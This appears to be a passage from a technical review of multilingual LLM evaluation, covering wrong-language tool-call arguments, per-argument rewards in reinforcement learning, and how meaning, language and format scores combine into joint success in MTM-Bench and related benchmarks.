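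Error rates in the table are lower for Igbo than for Chinese, mainly because models seldom copied Igbo words into their calls. Misunderstanding the request caused a larger share of the errors in Igbo than in Chinese. A developer who saw only the error rates might conclude that DeepSeek V3.2 understood Igbo better than Chinese.

The strict scoring also introduces some errors. The reviewers accepted translations that kept the general sense of a request, so "queen-size bed" could become "a large bed" in another language. If a model then passed "large bed" to the tool, the scoring marked the call wrong, even though the translated request did not contain the term "queen-size". Translating the request back into English before the call reduced language mismatches but did not return scores to the English level, because the translation often changed the exact words.

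In their error categories, Luo and colleagues distinguish wrong-language values that mean the same as the reference from those that are related but inexact and those that are wrong in meaning. This is close to scoring meaning and language separately, and it would put "gluten-free bread" and "white bread" in different categories.

The two conventions give opposite verdicts on the same calls:

| Value for the bread request | Meaning | Language, if the program expects Spanish | Language, if it expects English |
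|---|---|---|---|
| pan sin gluten | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| gluten-free bread | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| white bread | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Neither study presents its convention as right for every system. Chauhan and colleagues make an exception for tools that explicitly require another language, and Luo and colleagues say they don't advocate English-only interfaces. In both studies, telling models which language to use helped only partly. Telling Qwen2.5-14B to preserve the user's language raised its language rate from 52.3% to 59.9% and its full-match rate from 32.3% to 36.1%. In the English-only test, models told to use English still passed some non-English values.

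### A rule for each interface

Whether a tool call uses the right language therefore depends on what the receiving program accepts. The user's language doesn't determine this, and general language identification could at best report that "pan sin gluten" is Spanish. The required language can even vary within one conversation, as Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) found when they adapted a customer-service benchmark to Japanese in *J-tau*.

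They compared their version with one made mostly by machine translation, using the method of *SEATauBench* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages. In the machine-translated version, a customer wanted to cancel an order. The tool's description gave the permitted reasons in Japanese, so the model GLM-5.2 passed 不要になった ("no longer needed"), but the program behind the tool still accepted only the English reasons. The call failed twice, the model transferred the customer to a human agent, and the benchmark recorded a failure. The benchmark was at fault, because the model had followed the tool's description.

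Such faults were common in the shopping tasks. An LLM judge blamed the benchmark for 54 of GLM-5.2's 86 failures in the machine-translated version and 4 of its 63 in J-tau. For Qwen3.5-397B, the figures were 56 of 106 and 6 of 51. No one checked the judge's attributions by hand, but the difference is large, and the conflicting language rules explain most of it.

In another conversation, a customer gave his name as ダイキ・ジョンソン. The lookup failed because the database stored names in Latin letters. The model asked about the spelling, tried "Daiki Johnson" and found the account. It had to answer in Japanese, look up names in Latin letters and give cancellation reasons in English. An evaluator would need to record the accepted language for each argument and check that the tool description includes the same rule.

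English-only tools need not be a problem for strong models. When Yano and colleagues kept the tools in English for Japanese conversations about phone faults, GLM-5.2's score fell by 0.6 points and Qwen3.5-397B's rose by 2.3. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B lost 19 points, although its results varied widely between runs.

Mixing languages among the tools may be harder. In *SEATauBench*, the average success rate fell from 0.68 with English descriptions to 0.55 when some tools were described in Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian or Chinese. Most of the drop came with the first added language. Each further language also reduced the number of tools described in English, so the test can't separate the effect of mixing languages from the effect of having fewer English descriptions.

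### Language faults in longer tasks

In complete tasks, a wrong-language value is one of many possible faults. *BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests *agents*, models that carry out tasks in many steps, in 23 languages. An LLM labelled 1,600 failed attempts in English, Chinese, Thai and Tamil, using 39 kinds of error. Several of them concern the matter of this section:

- **Malformed arguments:** the values break the tool's declared format.
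- **Hallucinated arguments:** the agent invented values with no basis in the conversation.
- **Tool-use language failure:** the agent passed a translated value where the tool expected a fixed one, for example, or misread an English result while working in another language.
- **Wrong-language output:** the agent answered the user in the wrong language.

These errors can overlap. If a tool requires a whole number and the agent passes "dos", Spanish for "two", the value is in the wrong language and also breaks the format. The labeller could assign several errors to an attempt but had to choose one as the main cause.

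In BabelArena, explicitly language-related errors, mostly misuse of tools, were the main cause of 3–5% of failures for each of the five models tested. Tamil had the largest share. Chauhan and colleagues found a much higher figure, 58%, for Qwen2.5-14B, but they had selected turns where language mattered, and their model was older and smaller. Agents in BabelArena can also notice an error and try again, and they have many more opportunities to fail for other reasons.

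BabelArena's separate language score covers only text meant for the user, not tool calls. An agent could therefore write to the user in flawless Tamil, pass Chinese values to every tool and still get full marks for language.

The success score can miss language faults too. In one Telugu shopping task, Qwen-3.8-Max began by searching a Telugu catalogue with English phrases and found nothing. It eventually bought the right four products, but needed 201 tool calls, compared with 25 in the English version. Of its 158 product searches, 126 returned no results. Both attempts count as successes, so the difference shows only in the number of calls and empty results.

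### Rewarding each argument separately

Separate scores can also guide training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates several answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. Chauhan and colleagues compared three rewards for tool calls. The sparse reward gives 2 points for a full match, 0 if the call fails at the language stage and −1 for any other failure. The stepwise reward gives more points the further a call gets through the stages. The third reward scores each argument separately. Once the function and argument names are right, a judge scores the language of each value from 1 to 2.5, and the reward is the average. If one of two values is in the right language, the reward can be (2.5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.75.

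They also tried ordinary supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce the reference calls. The table shows the best saved version of the model from each method.

| Training method | Right language | Full match | Full match among calls in the right language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 61.3% | 43.3% | 70.6% |
| Stepwise reward | 72.2% | 51.0% | 70.6% |
| Reward split by argument | 74.0% | 55.3% | 74.7% |
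| Supervised training | 79.1% | 67.4% | 85.2% |

Splitting the reward by argument raised full match by 12 points over the sparse reward. Chauhan and colleagues attribute this gain to more detailed feedback. The sparse reward can also penalize the model for correcting the language. A call with an English value earns 0, but if the model changes it to a Spanish value that doesn't match the reference, the call earns −1.

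Supervised training did better still, beating the split reward by 5 points on language and 12 on full match (last column), so most of its advantage came from choosing the right value once the language was right. That makes sense, because supervised training shows the model the reference values, while the split reward comes from a judge told to ignore meaning.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. With a fixed amount of training, supervised learning reached 40.4% full match, compared with 51.5% for the split reward. Elsewhere, the paper reports 66.9%, almost equal to the supervised result, for what appears to be the same reinforcement learning method and reward. It doesn't explain the difference from 55.3%. Supervised training also lowered the model's score on English mathematics problems from 70.8% to 62.2%, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged.

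All of this training rewards values in the user's language, so a model could learn to copy the user's words even when a tool expects English. One result suggests that this risk is limited. Many values from fixed lists have to stay in English, and after reinforcement learning, 94.1% of all fixed-list values were in the right language, slightly more than before. But most mismatches occur in free text, and none of the tests required English free text in response to a Spanish request.

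## How three verdicts become one number, and what is lost

Multiplying the three verdicts on an answer gives a single score. The average of these scores over thousands of answers is harder to interpret, because it depends on whether a model's faults occur in the same answers or in different ones, and the separate scores for meaning, language and format don't show which.

### Multiply first, then average

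For n answers, joint success is

JS = (1/n) × Σ SCᵢ × LCᵢ × CCᵢ

where SCᵢ, LCᵢ and CCᵢ are the verdicts on answer i. The multiplication comes before the averaging. Multiplying the three component scores, which are already averages, usually gives a different result.

The table shows three made-up models with 1,000 answers each. Every model scores 80% on meaning, 80% on language and 80% on format. The rows are the eight possible outcomes for an answer.

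| Meaning | Language | Format | Model A: faults together | Model B: faults unrelated | Model C: faults apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 800 | 512 | 400 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 128 | 200 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 128 | 200 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 128 | 200 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 8 | 0 |

Joint success is 80% for model A, 51.2% for model B and 40% for model C. Multiplying the component scores (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) gives 51.2%, which is correct only for model B. Model B's faults are *independent*, meaning that passing some requirements doesn't change the chance of passing another.

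Models A and C are the two extremes. An answer that meets all three requirements meets each one, so joint success can't exceed the lowest component score. It is lowest when no answer has more than one fault. The share of failed answers is then (1 − SC) + (1 − LC) + (1 − CC), and subtracting this from 1 gives SC + LC + CC − 2. Therefore

max(0, SC + LC + CC − 2) ≤ JS ≤ min(SC, LC, CC)

Joint success also depends on the number of requirements. A model that meets each requirement independently 90% of the time has a joint success of 73% with three requirements and 35% with ten. A lower joint success on a test with more requirements therefore doesn't mean the model is worse at any of them.

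### Two models with almost the same joint success

Two models in MTM-Bench show how much the overlap between faults can matter. The first four rows of the table are the scores Zhan and colleagues published, and the last three are calculated from the formulas above.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning correctness | 92.5% | 80.0% |
| Language correctness | 90.6% | 79.6% |
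| Format correctness | 79.5% | 78.6% |
| Joint success | 67.8% | 68.1% |
| Lowest possible joint success | 62.6% | 38.2% |
| Joint success if faults were independent | 66.6% | 50.1% |
| Highest possible joint success | 79.5% | 78.6% |

MiniMax-M2.5 is worse than Claude Haiku 4.5 on all three requirements, yet its joint success is slightly higher, by about 7 answers out of 2,430, which is practically a tie. Claude Haiku 4.5's joint success is close to the rate expected if its faults were independent, while MiniMax-M2.5's is 18 points above its own expected rate. MiniMax-M2.5 has many more faults, but they are concentrated in the same answers.

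The published averages are enough to calculate how many requirements a failed answer breaks on average:

Broken requirements per failed answer = [(1 − SC) + (1 − LC) + (1 − CC)] ÷ (1 − JS)

For Claude Haiku 4.5 the ratio is 37.4 ÷ 32.2, or about 1.2, and for MiniMax-M2.5 it is 61.8 ÷ 31.9, or about 1.9. Both ratios are calculated here from the published figures, and Zhan and colleagues don't report them.

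The same figures put limits on how many failed answers had only one fault. Per 100 answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 had 32.2 failed answers and 37.4 faults, so 5.2 were extra faults, meaning the second or third in an answer. At most 5.2% of its answers therefore had more than one fault, so at least 84% of its failed answers broke exactly one requirement. MiniMax-M2.5 had 29.9 extra faults per 100 answers. Because a failed answer can have at most two extra faults, at least 47% of its failed answers broke two or three requirements.

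The averages don't show why MiniMax-M2.5's faults coincide. Some of its answers may have been empty or unusable, and an empty answer would presumably fail every check. Its contamination ratio is consistent with this, averaging only 4.1% although 20.4% of its answers failed on language, so the typical failure contained little foreign text. But answers with a single leftover English word would also produce a low ratio.

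The two models also fail on different tasks. In semantic reversal, joint success is 52.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 77.5% for MiniMax-M2.5. In the language purity tasks, it is 75.9% and 50.7%. They are nearly equal only in final-state extraction, at 74.7% and 76.0%. Users who need irony recognised and users who need room changes reported would therefore do better with different models, even though the overall scores are close.

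### What repairing one fault would gain

Fixing the format makes an answer succeed only if the answer has no other fault. Perfect formatting would therefore not necessarily help Claude Haiku 4.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 equally, even though their format scores are nearly the same. In the made-up example, models A, B and C all have a format score of 80%, but perfect formatting would add nothing to A's joint success, 12.8 points to B's and 20 points to C's.

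For the two real models, we can use the component scores and joint success to calculate the smallest and largest possible gain in joint success from fixing one requirement. At least 92.5 + 90.6 − 100 = 83.1% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers pass on both meaning and language. If all of these also passed on format, joint success would rise by at least 83.1 − 67.8 = 15.3 points. It can't rise by more than 20.5 points, because only 20.5% of the answers fail on format. The table gives the same calculation for each requirement.

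| Requirement repaired | Gain for Claude Haiku 4.5 (points) | Gain for MiniMax-M2.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 2.3 to 7.5 | 0 to 10.5 |
| Language | 4.2 to 9.4 | 0 to 10.5 |
| Format | 15.3 to 20.5 | 0 to 11.5 |

For Claude Haiku 4.5, format is clearly the best target. For MiniMax-M2.5, no requirement stands out, and fixing just one might bring no gain. The ranges would be even wider without the joint success rate. Based on the component scores alone, better formatting could add anywhere from 3.6 to 20.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 0 to 21.4 for MiniMax-M2.5.

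Counting the eight outcomes would replace these ranges with exact numbers. Other researchers can do this because Zhan and colleagues include the scored answers in their supplementary material. Even then, the numbers would be correct only if the repair left results on the other two requirements unchanged, and a real change to a model may affect them.

Multiplying the verdicts can also hide scoring errors. When human auditors reviewed 1,022 selected answers from MTM-Bench, they overturned at least one component verdict for 18.2% of them, but joint success changed for only 15.4%. For example, if the program wrongly fails an answer on language and the answer also breaks the format rule, correcting the language verdict leaves the product at 0.

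### Means, minimums and what they reward

Many benchmarks calculate an overall score from averages instead of from verdicts on single answers. The table applies four such rules to the two models.

| Rule | Claude Haiku 4.5 | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the component scores | 87.5% | 79.4% |
| Harmonic mean | 87.1% | 79.4% |
| Minimum | 79.5% | 78.6% |
| Product of the component scores | 66.6% | 50.1% |
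| Joint success, for comparison | 67.8% | 68.1% |

All four rules put Claude Haiku 4.5 ahead because it leads on every component and each rule rewards higher component scores. None of the rules can account for overlapping faults.

For a single answer, the product, the minimum and the harmonic mean (counted as 0 if any verdict is 0) are all 1 if the answer meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. They differ only when an evaluator averages each verdict across answers before combining them. The ordinary mean differs even for a single answer, because it gives two-thirds of full credit to an accurate, well-formed answer in the wrong language.

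A mean can therefore hide a serious weakness. Lonkar (2026) proved in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* that this holds for every weighted mean that gives each score some weight. Suppose system A scores 1 on two requirements and 0 on a critical third, while system B scores 0.5 on all three. With equal weights, A wins by 0.67 to 0.5, although it always fails the critical requirement. Giving that requirement more than half the weight would put B ahead, but A would still beat a system with slightly lower scores than B. In Lonkar's field, the critical fault might be a missing minus sign on a bank statement that the system otherwise reads perfectly.

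A *weighted mean* at least makes the priorities explicit. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *StructEval*, a test of 18 output formats, use this rule for text formats such as JSON:

Score = 0.2 × valid syntax + 0.8 × share of required elements present

A valid JSON file with seven of eight required elements scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.9. The score may fairly measure how much the model got right, but a program that needs the missing element might not run at all. For formats that produce an image or web page, the weights are 0.2 for code that runs, 0.1 for required keywords and 0.7 for correct answers to questions about the result, so a missing keyword lowers the score much less than it does for JSON.

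The *harmonic mean* gives more influence to low scores. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to combine three groups of tasks that test how well models handle long texts. A model with scores of 90, 90 and 30 has an ordinary mean of 70 and a harmonic mean of 54. (The paper gives 50.6 by mistake.) Near these values, raising the lowest score by one point adds about 1.08 points to the harmonic mean, while raising one of the others by one point adds about 0.12.

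In practice, the choice of rule often changes the order of models very little. When Huang and colleagues replaced the harmonic mean with the ordinary mean, none of their 26 models moved by more than three places, and with the minimum, the largest shift was seven. Strong models tend to be strong in all three groups, so they rank similarly under most rules. But in *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark for small models that process images and text, the choice between the ordinary and the harmonic mean moved a model by up to ten places. A shift that large matters to someone considering that model, even though the rankings as a whole remained similar.

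The *minimum* uses only the lowest score. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, argue that it is the right default where safety is critical, and that evaluators should always state which rule they use. They distinguish dependent requirements from independent ones. For example, a false statement is no better for being fluent, so high fluency shouldn't make up for low factual accuracy. Performance in English and performance in Spanish, however, can each be valuable without the other.

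To show how much the rule can matter, they reranked 54 models on HELM Lite, a leaderboard with ten sets of tasks. The five best models by mean score and the five best by minimum score did not overlap. However, this example overstates the rule's effect. The lowest score was typically for translation, measured with BLEU, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference translation. Good translations can have low BLEU scores because a sentence can be translated in many ways. The minimum therefore largely ranked the models by BLEU, and would have done so even if translation had been one of their better skills. Taking a minimum makes sense only if the scores are on comparable scales.

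Gilda and Gilda call the minimum of the component scores the conservative choice. It is conservative compared with a mean, but optimistic when every answer must meet all three requirements, because the share of answers that do so cannot exceed the lowest component score. Claude Haiku 4.5's minimum of 79.5% is almost 12 points above the share of its answers that met all three.

### Seven metrics in a plain mean

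An unweighted mean of several metrics still gives more weight to whatever more of those metrics measure. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a *schema*, which specifies the fields a JSON answer must contain and the type of each value. The texts came from Wikipedia, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. The overall score is the unweighted mean of seven metrics, with a deduction for models that could not take the whole test. The table shows the top two models.

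| Metric | What it measures | GPT-5.4 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON pass rate | Valid JSON that follows the schema | 0.993 | 0.965 |
| Type safety | Numbers, text and so on where the schema requires them | 0.993 | 0.965 |
| Path recall | Expected fields that are present | 0.988 | 0.959 |
| Structure coverage | Match between expected and actual fields | 0.981 | 0.957 |
| Value accuracy | Values that match the reference exactly | 0.798 | 0.804 |
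| Faithfulness | Words shared with the reference values | 0.869 | 0.868 |
| Perfect response | Whole answers identical to the reference | 0.469 | 0.508 |
| **Overall** | **Mean of the seven** | **0.870** | **0.861** |

GPT-5.4 is ahead overall, but the first four metrics measure structure and make up 57% of the score. On the other three, GLM-4.7 has a higher mean than GPT-5.4, about 0.727 compared with 0.712. The four structural metrics also overlap heavily. JSON pass rate and type safety are identical to three decimal places for all 21 models, so the mean effectively counts one property twice.

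GPT-5.4's lead doesn't depend entirely on this imbalance. If structure and content each counted for half, it would still win, by about 0.850 to 0.844. GLM-4.7 would win only if structure counted for less than about 35%. Which model is better therefore depends on how much structure matters relative to content, and using the plain mean sets that weighting implicitly.

Changing how much each metric counts doesn't always matter much. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of tool calls in long financial tasks, averages six metrics scored by an LLM judge and three calculated by a program. Giving the two groups equal weight raises Claude Opus 4.6's overall score from about 0.79 to 0.83 but hardly changes the ranking of the 13 models.

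In the Structured Output Benchmark, perfect response is the closest counterpart to joint success, because a single wrong value or missing field makes the whole answer fail. GPT-5.4 is only sixth on this metric, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview, 15th overall, is fourth. But perfect response is stricter than MTM-Bench's joint success. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a model gives a film director's nationality as "United States" when the reference is "American". The whole answer fails even though the meaning is right, because the value is not an exact match.

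The overall score also merges three kinds of source. Wikipedia questions have about 93% of the weight because there are far more of them. GPT-5.4's value accuracy is 82.5% on these questions, 54.6% on scanned documents and 18.0% on meeting transcripts, yet its combined figure is 79.8%. Gemma-4-31B has the highest value accuracy on scanned documents but ranks 14th overall. A company that needs to extract data from meetings would learn little from the overall score.

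Singh and colleagues also rank their own company's product, Interfaze-Beta, which came sixth. Using a plain mean gave it no obvious advantage, since it came fifth on both value accuracy and perfect response.

### When a structural fault sets the content score to zero

The content scores in this benchmark are not independent of structure. Singh and colleagues multiply several metrics, including value accuracy and faithfulness, by a *gate*:

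Gate = valid JSON × object or list at the top level × follows the schema

Each factor is 1 or 0, so one structural failure sets the content scores to 0. A second gate checks how well the fields match those in the reference. For Wikipedia questions, value accuracy and faithfulness fall to 0 if the match is below 0.95. For documents and meetings, they fall gradually once the match is below 0.90. A match of 0.72, for example, leaves (0.72 ÷ 0.90)² = 64% of the score.

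Combining gates with a mean can penalize errors in form much more than errors in content. An answer with the right structure can score 4/7, or 0.57, even if every value is wrong, while a missing closing bracket reduces an answer with every value right to 0 on all seven metrics.

Gating can make a format problem look like a content problem. GPT-OSS-20B has the lowest value accuracy on Wikipedia questions, 0.693, but only 85.8% of its answers follow the schema. Dividing accuracy by schema compliance, as in the Bengali comparison, suggests that about 81% of the values in the compliant answers were right. The same division gives about 80% for GPT-5, whose published value accuracy is ten points higher. These estimates are again rough, partly because the second gate also lowers some scores. Still, a developer who tried to fix GPT-OSS-20B's reading of the source texts would probably be working on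 the wrong problem.

Gating makes sense because a program that can't read an answer gets no correct values from it, so a gated score is closer to what the program's owner receives. But the score is misleading if readers take it as a measure of whether the model found the right content. MTM-Bench applies the all-or-nothing rule only when computing joint success.

### The case for a single number

Joint success is the most important figure for someone who needs all three requirements met, like the employee who wants a Chinese summary, because it estimates how often an answer is usable as it stands. From the component scores alone, a reader could tell only that between 38.2% and 78.6% of MiniMax-M2.5's answers met all three requirements.

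A buyer also has to choose one model, which requires some way of weighing strengths against weaknesses. Lonkar accepts composite scores for this purpose, but wants the organisation first to set a maximum error rate for each critical requirement and reject any system that may exceed one of these limits. The organisation then ranks the rest by an overall score.

This method needs large tests, because a model with no observed errors may still have a small error rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a model must answer about 2,995 independent items without an error. MTM-Bench has only 2,430 test cases per model, and the 27 versions of each base item are not independent.

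Joint success is less useful to someone who can easily repair one kind of fault. Suppose a company has a program that fixes every format error without changing the meaning or language. It then needs to know how many answers pass on both meaning and language. That share is at least 83.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and at most 79.6% for MiniMax-M2.5, so the company should prefer Claude Haiku 4.5 by at least 3.5 points, although the two models are level on joint success. If the company could repair the language instead, it could not choose between the models from the published figures, because their possible ranges for meaning and format together overlap. With the eight outcome counts, a user could choose in either case by adding up the outcomes that are acceptable or repairable.

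## What the separate scores show across 20 models

On average, the 20 models in MTM-Bench meet the meaning requirement in 89.3% of answers, the language requirement in 90.5% and the format requirement in 88.0%. Their average joint success, meaning that an answer meets all three, is 74.5%, ranging from 53.7% for LLaMA-3.1-8B to 84.0% for Qwen3-Max. These averages imply that a failed answer breaks 1.26 requirements on average and that at least 73% of failed answers break only one. The requirement broken most often differs from model to model.

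The table gives the scores that Zhan and colleagues published, as percentages. The last three columns are joint success within each task family.

| Model | Meaning | Language | Format | Joint success | Semantic reversal | Final-state extraction | Language purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 93.7 | 94.9 | 92.5 | 84.0 | 89.1 | 80.1 | 82.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.8 | 94.6 | 92.3 | 82.2 | 89.4 | 80.4 | 76.9 |
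| Qwen3.5-Plus | 91.3 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 82.0 | 92.7 | 77.0 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93.5 | 93.5 | 90.8 | 81.5 | 87.8 | 75.4 | 81.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.0 | 94.9 | 89.3 | 79.9 | 91.5 | 70.9 | 77.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90.9 | 94.5 | 90.5 | 79.6 | 86.3 | 75.6 | 76.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 90.8 | 92.7 | 90.1 | 78.6 | 83.0 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 93.8 | 94.4 | 86.9 | 78.1 | 92.8 | 63.1 | 78.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 88.6 | 76.7 | 80.4 | 72.2 | 77.7 |
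| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.2 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 84.8 | 75.9 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 91.1 | 87.8 | 90.8 | 76.5 | 77.5 | 75.3 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 75.8 | 84.8 | 68.3 | 74.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 91.8 | 91.0 | 87.6 | 74.1 | 73.0 | 78.0 | 71.2 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 88.0 | 89.3 | 91.5 | 74.0 | 81.5 | 70.0 | 70.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7 | 91.9 | 89.9 | 72.7 | 73.3 | 77.9 | 66.9 |
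| MiniMax-M2.7 | 85.1 | 84.7 | 82.0 | 71.9 | 74.6 | 79.1 | 61.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.0 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 68.1 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 50.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.5 | 90.6 | 79.5 | 67.8 | 52.7 | 74.7 | 75.9 |
| LLaMA-3 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 79.9 | 57.3 | 53.8 | 57.7 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 76.1 | 81.6 | 83.9 | 53.7 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 64.6 |
| **Mean** | **89.3** | **90.5** | **88.0** | **74.5** | **78.6** | **72.8** | **72.2** |

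Bigger models don't always do better. GPT-5.4-mini is 1.6 points ahead of GPT-5.4 on joint success, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is 4.0 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash-Lite's lead is 2.5 points on both language and format but only half a point on meaning. Longer outputs don't guarantee success either. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, produced an average of 344 tokens (words or pieces of words) per test case and Qwen3-Max only 20, yet their joint success is similar.

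### The same score for different reasons

OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex has the highest meaning score of the 20 models, at 93.8%, but ranks 15th on format with 86.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ranks third on format with 92.4% but 15th on meaning with 87.2%. Both score 94.4% on language, and their joint success differs by only 1.4 points.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both score 76.7% on joint success. Sonnet scores 5.4 points higher on meaning, while Flash-Lite scores 3.8 points higher on format and 1.4 points higher on language. The next table gives each model's smallest and largest possible gain in joint success if one kind of fault disappeared and nothing else changed. The ranges are calculated from the published scores in the same way as for Claude Haiku 4.5 and MiniMax-M2.5.

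| Requirement repaired | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 3.2 to 6.2 | 4.9 to 7.4 | 10.1 to 12.8 |
| Language | 2.6 to 5.6 | 4.5 to 7.0 | 2.9 to 5.6 |
| Format | 10.1 to 13.1 | 8.9 to 11.4 | 4.9 to 7.6 |

The developers of Sonnet and Codex would gain most by working on format, and the developers of Flash-Lite by working on meaning. A program can often detect an extra sentence, but a wrong room number looks just like a right one. Despite the tie, then, a user who can't check the content of each answer has reason to prefer Sonnet, which gets the meaning wrong in 7.4% of answers, compared with 12.8% for Flash-Lite. A user with software that repairs formatting would also do better with Sonnet, since at least 85.6% of its answers pass on both meaning and language, compared with at most 84.3% of Flash-Lite's.

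Codex and Flash-Lite are the clearest examples of a wider pattern. Across the 20 models, the rank correlation between meaning and format is only about 0.34, so a model that usually gets the content right may still not follow format instructions. Even that correlation depends on four models that are poor at nearly everything (the two MiniMax models, LLaMA-3, and LLaMA-3.1-8B). Without them, it is about −0.2. With so few models, neither correlation is reliably different from zero. Language correctness, by contrast, has a rank correlation of about 0.91 with joint success.

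### Where each task family fails

| Task family | Meaning | Language | Format | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic reversal | 92.5% | 88.8% | 90.6% | 78.6% |
| Final-state extraction | 93.7% | 94.8% | 79.6% | 72.8% |
| Language purity | 81.6% | 87.8% | 93.6% | 72.2% |

Models have almost the same joint success rate on extraction and language purity tasks, but they fail in different ways. When they fail at extraction, they have usually found the right value but added something to it, which the task forbids. Perfect formatting alone would raise joint success on extraction from 72.8% to at least 88.5%. In the language purity tasks, they follow limits such as the one-sentence rule well but often leave out or distort part of the update.

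The second of these findings depends on which LLM is the judge. Zhan and colleagues' counts imply that, with GPT-4.1's verdicts, meaning correctness in the language purity family would be between 88.5% and 91.2%, slightly above the language score of 87.8%, so language would become the most common fault. The finding on extraction doesn't depend on the judge, because no LLM scores those answers.

Zhan and colleagues print sample outputs labeled by type of error. In one language purity item that required Chinese, some models reported the right change but wrote it in Spanish. In another, the models reported the right change in Spanish but left some words in English, such as those for rooms. In an extraction item that asked for the value alone, models gave the correct final deadline but added other text around it.

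A model's overall score can also hide large differences between task families. GPT-5.3-Codex ranks first of the 20 at semantic reversal, with 92.8%, but third from last at extraction, with 63.1%. Its lead over Qwen3.5-Plus at semantic reversal is only about one answer in 810. Its low extraction score is probably due to format, since Codex fails on format in 13.1% of all its answers and extraction has the strictest format rules. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't give each model's component scores within each family. Claude Opus 4.1 shows the opposite pattern, ranking 17th at semantic reversal and fourth at extraction. Codex has the higher overall joint success, 78.1% to 74.1%, so someone choosing between the two by that score would get a model that is 15 points worse at extracting dates and deadlines.

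### The response language matters most

The table gives joint success for each role and language, averaged over the other two roles. The range is the highest figure minus the lowest, and the last column gives the 95% interval that Zhan and colleagues report for that range.

| Role | English | Spanish | Chinese | Range (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 81.9% | 71.1% | 70.6% | 11.3 | 8.3 to 15.6 |
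| Source text | 72.9% | 75.8% | 75.0% | 2.9 | 1.2 to 4.9 |
| Instruction | 74.4% | 75.5% | 73.7% | 1.8 | 0.6 to 3.3 |

The response language therefore affects joint success about four times as much as the language of the source text and six times as much as the language of the instruction. The range in joint success across response languages exceeds the range across source-text languages by 8.4 points under the original judge and by 5.5 points (interval 2.7 to 9.3) under GPT-4.1. Zhan and colleagues also fitted a regression that controls for the model and the item. It gives the same differences between languages as the simple averages, as expected, because every model answered every item in all 27 combinations.

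Language correctness is 10.5 points lower for Chinese responses than for English ones, and meaning correctness is 9.1 points lower. Part of the gap in meaning correctness may come from the judge, which is less reliable on Chinese answers. Format correctness stays between 87.3% and 88.7% in all three languages.

The effect of response language also depends on how much the model has to write. Scores differ by up to 16.3 points between response languages in semantic reversal and 18.0 in language purity, but only 5.2 in extraction, where Chinese responses (74.6%) do as well as English ones (74.3%). In 21 of the 30 extraction items, the answer is mostly numbers, times or names, so the model has few chances to make mistakes in Chinese.

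English source texts have the lowest joint success of the three source languages. Language correctness is 88.9% for English sources and 92.8% for Spanish ones. This may be because models carry English words from the source into their Spanish or Chinese answers.

Switching from English to Chinese instructions raises language correctness from 88.2% to 92.5%, while meaning and format each fall by less than one point. The total number of faults drops from 34.7 to 32.1 per 100 answers, but the remaining faults overlap less, so slightly more answers contain at least one. Joint success therefore falls slightly, from 74.4% to 73.7%. A developer who looked only at joint success would miss the improvement in language correctness.

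### Why the number of mismatches is a poor guide

It would be natural to expect a task to get harder as more languages are involved. The results don't follow that order.

| Combination | Languages involved | Response language also appears in | Language correctness | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three roles match | 1 | Instruction and source text | 97.5% | 82.9% |
| Only the instruction differs | 2 | Source text | 93.9% | 79.5% |
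| Only the source text differs | 2 | Instruction | 91.3% | 74.6% |
| Only the response differs | 2 | Neither | 86.0% | 69.4% |
| All three differ | 3 | Neither | 87.1% | 70.5% |

Joint success in the three groups with two languages ranges from 69.4% to 79.5%, and the group with three languages falls inside that range. The differences between groups depend on whether the response language appears elsewhere in the prompt. Joint success is 82.9% when the response language appears in both the instruction and the source text, and averages 77.1% when it appears in only one of them and 70.0% when it appears in neither. Each response language is equally common in every group, so these differences can't arise simply because Chinese or Spanish is harder to write than English.

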